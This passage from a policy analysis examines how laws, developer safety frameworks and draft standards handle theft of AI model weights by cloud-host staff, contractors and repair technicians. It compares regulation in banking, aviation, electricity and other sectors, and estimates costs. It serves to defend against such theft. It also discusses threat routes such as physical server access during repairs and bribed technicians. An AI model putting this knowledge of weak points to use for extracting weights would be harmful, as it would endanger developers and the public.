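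SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A vendor's engineer could therefore copy a checkpoint and sell it without meeting that part of the definition. A reporting rule for maintenance should cover the theft itself, since any injury might come much later.

New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. It creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to check their vendors' security. The department therefore has useful experience, though its banking rules don't automatically apply to AI developers.

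### Cybersecurity laws that cover data centres

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud companies, data-centre operators and managed service providers (firms that install, run or maintain other organisations' computer systems) to manage the security risks from their "direct suppliers or service providers". Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 lists terms to include in their supply contracts where appropriate, including background checks on suppliers' staff, a right to audit and security requirements for subcontractors. These terms are close to those EU banks must put in their own contracts.

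A developer that rents machines benefits only indirectly, because these terms give rights to the host, not its tenant. The directive's data-centre category also excludes buildings that a company runs only for its own use. A developer could therefore avoid that category by owning its data centre, even though its vendors would do the same repairs.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses them only for itself. A large training cluster would easily exceed either threshold. The bill also covers managed service providers and lets regulators designate critical suppliers.

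### What the developers' own policies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, contains no clause on the staff of cloud hosts or hardware suppliers. For models that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry stop "employees and contractors" from getting around the rules on internal use. This recommendation concerns misuse of a model, not repairs, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

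Anthropic's policy also makes a recommendation that is more useful for maintenance: "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" to prevent opportunistic theft of weights. Such controls could have stopped the LiteLLM malware from reaching a developer's servers, but they would not stop a technician from carrying a drive out of the building.

The policy also requires one senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to review major contracts for consistency with it. That review would be a good time to ask a cloud host who repairs its machines and when the host can bypass a customer's approval. The policy doesn't require either question, although outsiders had already used a contractor's access to reach one of Anthropic's models in April.

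Older plans give more detail, mainly about employees. In a non-binding description from October 2024, Anthropic planned to make access to weights temporary and to require approval from several people. Its plans for clearance levels and permissions covered employees, and its section on buying hardware covered their devices and accessories, not servers. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to expose intruders. A fake copy on a storage system could catch a dishonest vendor too, since no ordinary repair requires opening it.

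OpenAI and Google DeepMind also state their security commitments in general terms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists access management and supply-chain security among its safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. Neither framework specifies which technicians a cloud host should vet, or how thoroughly.

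### Whether a cloud host's staff are insiders

Anthropic's earlier policy was more specific, and its wording started a public dispute about cloud hosts' staff. Version 2.2, from May 2025, described the ASL-3 security standard, meant to protect weights against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams and internal employees. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

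In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. He wrote in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company had promised to withstand espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host its models. With help from a senior executive, such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors, so on his reading the exclusion didn't cover the hosts' staff.

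Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. He later told Habryka that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the threat was outside the policy's scope. He understood insiders to include people at other companies who have authorised access, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

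The policy's text supports Habryka's reading better. The footnote was attached to the words "internal employees", and another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. In the change log, Anthropic justified the exclusion by referring to the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft. Karnofsky's reading does fit a common use of "insider" in security. RAND's report on model weights gives company employees as an example of insiders, so the term could include others, though the report mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses the threat.

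They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka and others had expected it to cover 50 to 100 people, but he estimated that Karnofsky's definition would include 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. He then said that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the footnote referred to systems.

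The difference between weights and systems matters for repairs. If a host lets a technician open a server for three hours, the technician has temporary access to a system that processes weights but no permission to read them. If hosts' staff count as insiders, the footnote's wording puts this technician in the excluded group. Just-in-time access, which is meant to make vendors less dangerous, would then move them outside the standard. Karnofsky said he understood the standard to cover such people, and under his narrower definition it would still cover this technician.

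Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three hosts had a capable espionage team, and about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve such a theft, and another critic pointed out that they could go to prison for it. These are guesses about what a company's leaders would decide. A more ordinary threat is a bribed technician acting alone, without any executive's approval.

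The exchange did not establish whether a host's staff could extract the weights. Clinton declined to discuss particular partners, and Habryka was inferring the hosts' security from public information. Amazon's Nitro System protects well against a remote administrator, but its design can't rule out a physical attack (see the earlier section on repairs).

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy required particular safeguards at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide them. In the current version, Anthropic calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks developers to argue that they can withstand particular attackers. The disputed wording is gone, but the question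 remains unsettled because the policy doesn't define "insider" or mention hosts' staff.

Habryka suggested an explicit exception for major cloud hosts or, failing that, a clearer definition. For maintenance, developers would do better to list a host's staff and its subcontractors as separate groups and state how well they expect to withstand each. A developer could then admit that it can't yet stop a theft backed by executives while still promising protection against a lone technician.

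### What the draft standards leave out

Two draft standards for AI data centres might eventually supply the missing detail, but neither covers a whole repair. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative. It can therefore help an operator secure a BMC, but not decide whether to trust the technician who replaces it. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

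Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard has a different gap. It covers personnel and suppliers, but maintenance isn't among the ten NIST control families it draws on. Thiergart and colleagues limited this version to measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip designs. SL5 may still need maintenance rules, because the draft adds to existing high-security standards, and most of their controls would still be necessary. A later version is supposed to show which ones.

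In February 2026, FAI published a gap analysis of the established standards, including several from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common type of security audit. It found that these standards work well for ordinary computing but were not designed for AI training. For example, many security tools inspect traffic entering or leaving a data centre, while most traffic in a training cluster stays inside it. The standards also don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoints.

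FAI recommends starting from NIST's high-impact controls and adapting them to AI. This would help with maintenance, because the high baseline has stricter rules than the moderate one NIST used for supercomputers. One of these rules, MA-4(3), requires a vendor to work from a system about as secure as the one it is repairing. Otherwise, the operator has to disconnect the component and clear its data first. Under this rule, a vendor couldn't log in to a checkpoint store from an ordinary office laptop.

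The analysis assumes that one company owns the data centre and is its only user. This makes the problem manageable, but it leaves out rented clouds, where the developer has the least control over repairs. FAI says that until better standards exist, developers and operators must either treat AI clusters like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

### What each sector could contribute

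Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that AI governance at the highest levels of capability may need to look more like nuclear or financial regulation than like today's approach to software. This is a general comparison, not a proposal for vendor access. The matches in the table are inferences from how the rules work in each sector.

| Sector | Rule that would suit AI | Who could enforce it | Main difficulty |
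|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | One inspection of a shared supplier for all its customers | A government examiner | Examiners would need new powers and technical skills |
| Aviation | A qualified person signs before a machine returns to service | The developer or the host | The signature may be false |
| Electricity | The operator can see every vendor session and cut it off | The developer at its own site, an examiner at a host | A tenant doesn't control the host's connections |
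| Nuclear power | Companies share vetting results and warnings | A government agency | It needs legislation and a fair appeal |
| Telecoms | A vendor uses separate workstations for rival customers | The developer, through its contract | A small customer may be unable to demand it |

Licensing repair companies, an important part of aviation regulation, would suit AI less well. An accelerator's maker controls the firmware and many of the repair instructions, so it might be the only company able to qualify. Licensing would then strengthen the supplier that developers already find hardest to replace. Aviation partly avoids this problem by making manufacturers provide maintenance instructions to others. Licensing could give AI developers a choice of repair companies only if regulators made a similar rule for accelerators.

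### Who would supervise the vendors

For rented clouds, the best starting point is the American banking model, in which examiners can inspect a supplier without designating it first. An AI version would let one team, acting for every developer that rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, inspect how those companies control their technicians. EU and British financial regulators already oversee these companies, but only for their services to financial firms, so the regulators couldn't order changes to how a cloud company repairs a training cluster.

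In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise hosts under NIS2. The AI Office could ask a developer how it protects its weights, but if the developer answered that the host handles repairs, the office would need help from the host's regulator to check that answer.

An outside examiner is especially valuable because a host can also be an investor and a competitor. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, host its models and develop their own. Microsoft has the same three roles with OpenAI. An investor has a reason to protect the developer's weights, since a theft would reduce the value of its stake, but a competitor could gain from that theft. The developer may also hesitate to report poor security at a company that supplies its funding and computing infrastructure.

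Anthropic's current rules for reviewers of its risk reports could help here. Anthropic bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing them, and says reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on it for their revenue and reputation. The first rule would disqualify a host that owned shares in Anthropic. A similar rule should disqualify an assessor that relied on the host for most of its income, which might exclude some of the private assessors that cloud companies pay today.

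Anthropic's policy also suggests that developers under a credible shared safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. If a tenant and a host that develops its own models were both under such a regime, the tenant could spend less on defending against the host's executives. The regime would have to inspect the host's actual repairs to justify that trust. The tenant would still need escorts and logs, because a technician could steal the weights for money or for a foreign state.

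Another useful feature of electricity regulation is that an industry body writes the technical standards and a government regulator makes them binding. The SL5 Task Force already resembles the industry body. Contributors to its draft include security leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, according to Thiergart and colleagues. They know what a repair involves, but their employers would have to pay for strict rules. In electricity, FERC can tell the industry to fill a gap, as it did with vendors' remote sessions, but no regulator has that power over the SL5 Task Force.

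Governments could use their buying power while they decide on a regulator. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that governments make secure development practices a condition of contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. It argued that this would have nearly the same effect as regulating the market, because most frontier developers use the same American clouds. The Pentagon's ban on engineers in China shows how quickly a large customer can change a host's practices. But a host can assign separate staff to its government work, so the contract terms would have to cover the clusters that train models for the public.

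### Seeing which suppliers developers share

A supervisor would first need to know which vendors serve several developers. In 2026, several AI developers that used the same outside testing firm, Irregular, had incidents during model evaluations. The incidents didn't concern maintenance, and Irregular didn't necessarily cause them, but they are evidence that competing developers can depend on the same small company, just as they share suppliers of accelerators and storage.

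The same specialists also help write the rules. Irregular's chief technology officer, for example, contributed to the SL5 draft. So few people have this expertise that excluding them would weaken the standards. But a regulator should know about such overlaps when it chooses someone to check a developer's work.

A register like the one EU banks keep would reveal most of the shared suppliers with little work. Ten developers with 100 important vendors each would produce 1,000 entries, which a few people could compare by hand. The entries should include the main subcontractors, because two developers might use different storage vendors that hire the same repair firm. The register would also be valuable to spies, so developers should send it to the supervisor but not publish it.

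### Which assets should set the level of protection

Tiering data centres by megawatts, as the electricity rules tier power plants largely by how much they can generate, would be a mistake for controls against theft of model weights. A single server with eight 192-gigabyte accelerators has about 1.5 terabytes of accelerator memory, three times the size of the half-terabyte model in the first section, so one machine in a small rented room can hold the same weights as a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

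Revenue is no better a criterion, as the British telecoms tiers show. SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a new developer below that limit could still lose dangerous model weights. It would be better to give each system two ratings, one for what a vendor could copy from it and one for what a vendor could stop.

| System | Harm if a vendor copies its data | Harm if a vendor stops it |
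|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint storage | High | High |
| One server running the newest model for users | High | Low, if others can take over |
| Cooling controls for a training hall | Low | High |
| One server running a model with public weights | Low | Low |

The rating for theft should depend on what someone could do with the model if it were stolen. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs more protection than an older one that couldn't. Cooling contractors would face strict limits on changing the controls, but would not need the vetting that storage administrators need.

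A supervisor should also rate the vendor's combined access. If one company can send firmware to five developers' clusters, its update system should get a higher rating than it would for access to any single cluster. This would avoid the problem that low-impact power sites had with shared turbine makers.

### Whether a developer can audit or leave its supplier

A bank's right to audit its cloud provider would be awkward to copy in AI, because a host that develops its own models won't want a rival's staff studying its data centres. The rival, in turn, won't want to reveal to the host which parts of its model it worries about most. A shared independent auditor could solve both problems by telling each developer only whether its own machines passed and what the host must fix.

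The right to leave a host is more realistic for serving a model than for training one. Anthropic already offers its models through three clouds, so it could presumably move some users if one host failed an inspection. Training a large model requires many thousands of connected accelerators at one site or a few. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour each, keeping 100,000 accelerators idle as a backup would cost $180 million a month. Moving to another type of accelerator would also require rewriting and testing software.

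Using several hosts also increases the risk of theft. Suppose each of three hosts independently has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance that at least one does is almost 3%, and a thief needs only one copy. But if each host is out of service 1% of the time, all three would be out together only one-millionth of the time. Banking regulators encourage alternatives mainly to keep services running. An AI regulator that copied this approach should limit how many hosts may hold the most dangerous weights.

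Developers can hardly threaten to leave their accelerator supplier, because few companies make suitable chips. NVIDIA, the largest, has also invested in several developers. The telecoms duty to plan for losing a supplier would still help, as long as nobody expects the developer to replace the supplier completely. The developer could keep spare boards, approved copies of older firmware and enough trained staff to run the cluster for several months without new updates, but it would still need the chip maker to fix a newly discovered flaw in the firmware.

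Developers have more choice of cooling contractors, server repair firms and some software suppliers. Contract terms on auditing, subcontractors and departures work best for these vendors, because the developer can credibly threaten to hire someone else. A regulator should therefore leave most of these vendors to the developer and spend its time on hosts and chip makers.

### What the rules would cost

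The easiest rule to copy is aviation's signed release. Before signing, a qualified engineer would confirm that the right part was installed, that no extra device remains and that the attestation matches. At 15 minutes per check, the earlier estimate of 8 server repairs a day would mean two hours of checks a day, and 21 repairs would mean a little over five. A developer can introduce this immediately at its own site without a licence or a new law.

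Separate workstations are also cheap. If each of the vendors' 60 accounts in the earlier example needed a $2,000 laptop, the total would be $120,000. Separate laptops would inconvenience a vendor that serves several rival developers, but they would make malware less likely to spread from one developer's network to another's.

Shared vetting would cost more and would need government help. If the hosts had to vet 3,000 people, the upper end of Habryka's estimate, the first round would cost $6 million at an assumed $2,000 each. That is little compared with the price of a large cluster, but a mistake could keep an honest technician out of work at every developer. The scheme should therefore include a right of appeal as well as shared warnings, as the nuclear industry's does. Without access to government records, it would mostly spread the results of weak private checks.

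Government inspections of hosts would need few people compared with bank inspections. Twenty examiners at $250,000 each, including travel and overheads, would cost $5 million a year. Recruitment would be a bigger problem than funding, because AI companies want the same engineers and can pay them more.

The most expensive rule would be the nuclear industry's near-total ban on incoming connections to its most sensitive systems. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype isolated environments to measure the loss of productivity and planned to run some models in such environments soon, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). It hasn't published the results. If isolation made 1,000 researchers 5% less productive, and each cost $1 million a year, the loss would be about $50 million a year.

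Anthropic also said the project had not focused on matching physical security controls, because other work took priority. Isolation would make those controls more important, because vendors that could no longer log in remotely would have to send more technicians to the site. A developer should therefore have escorts and a way to clear machines ready before it cuts the remote connections.
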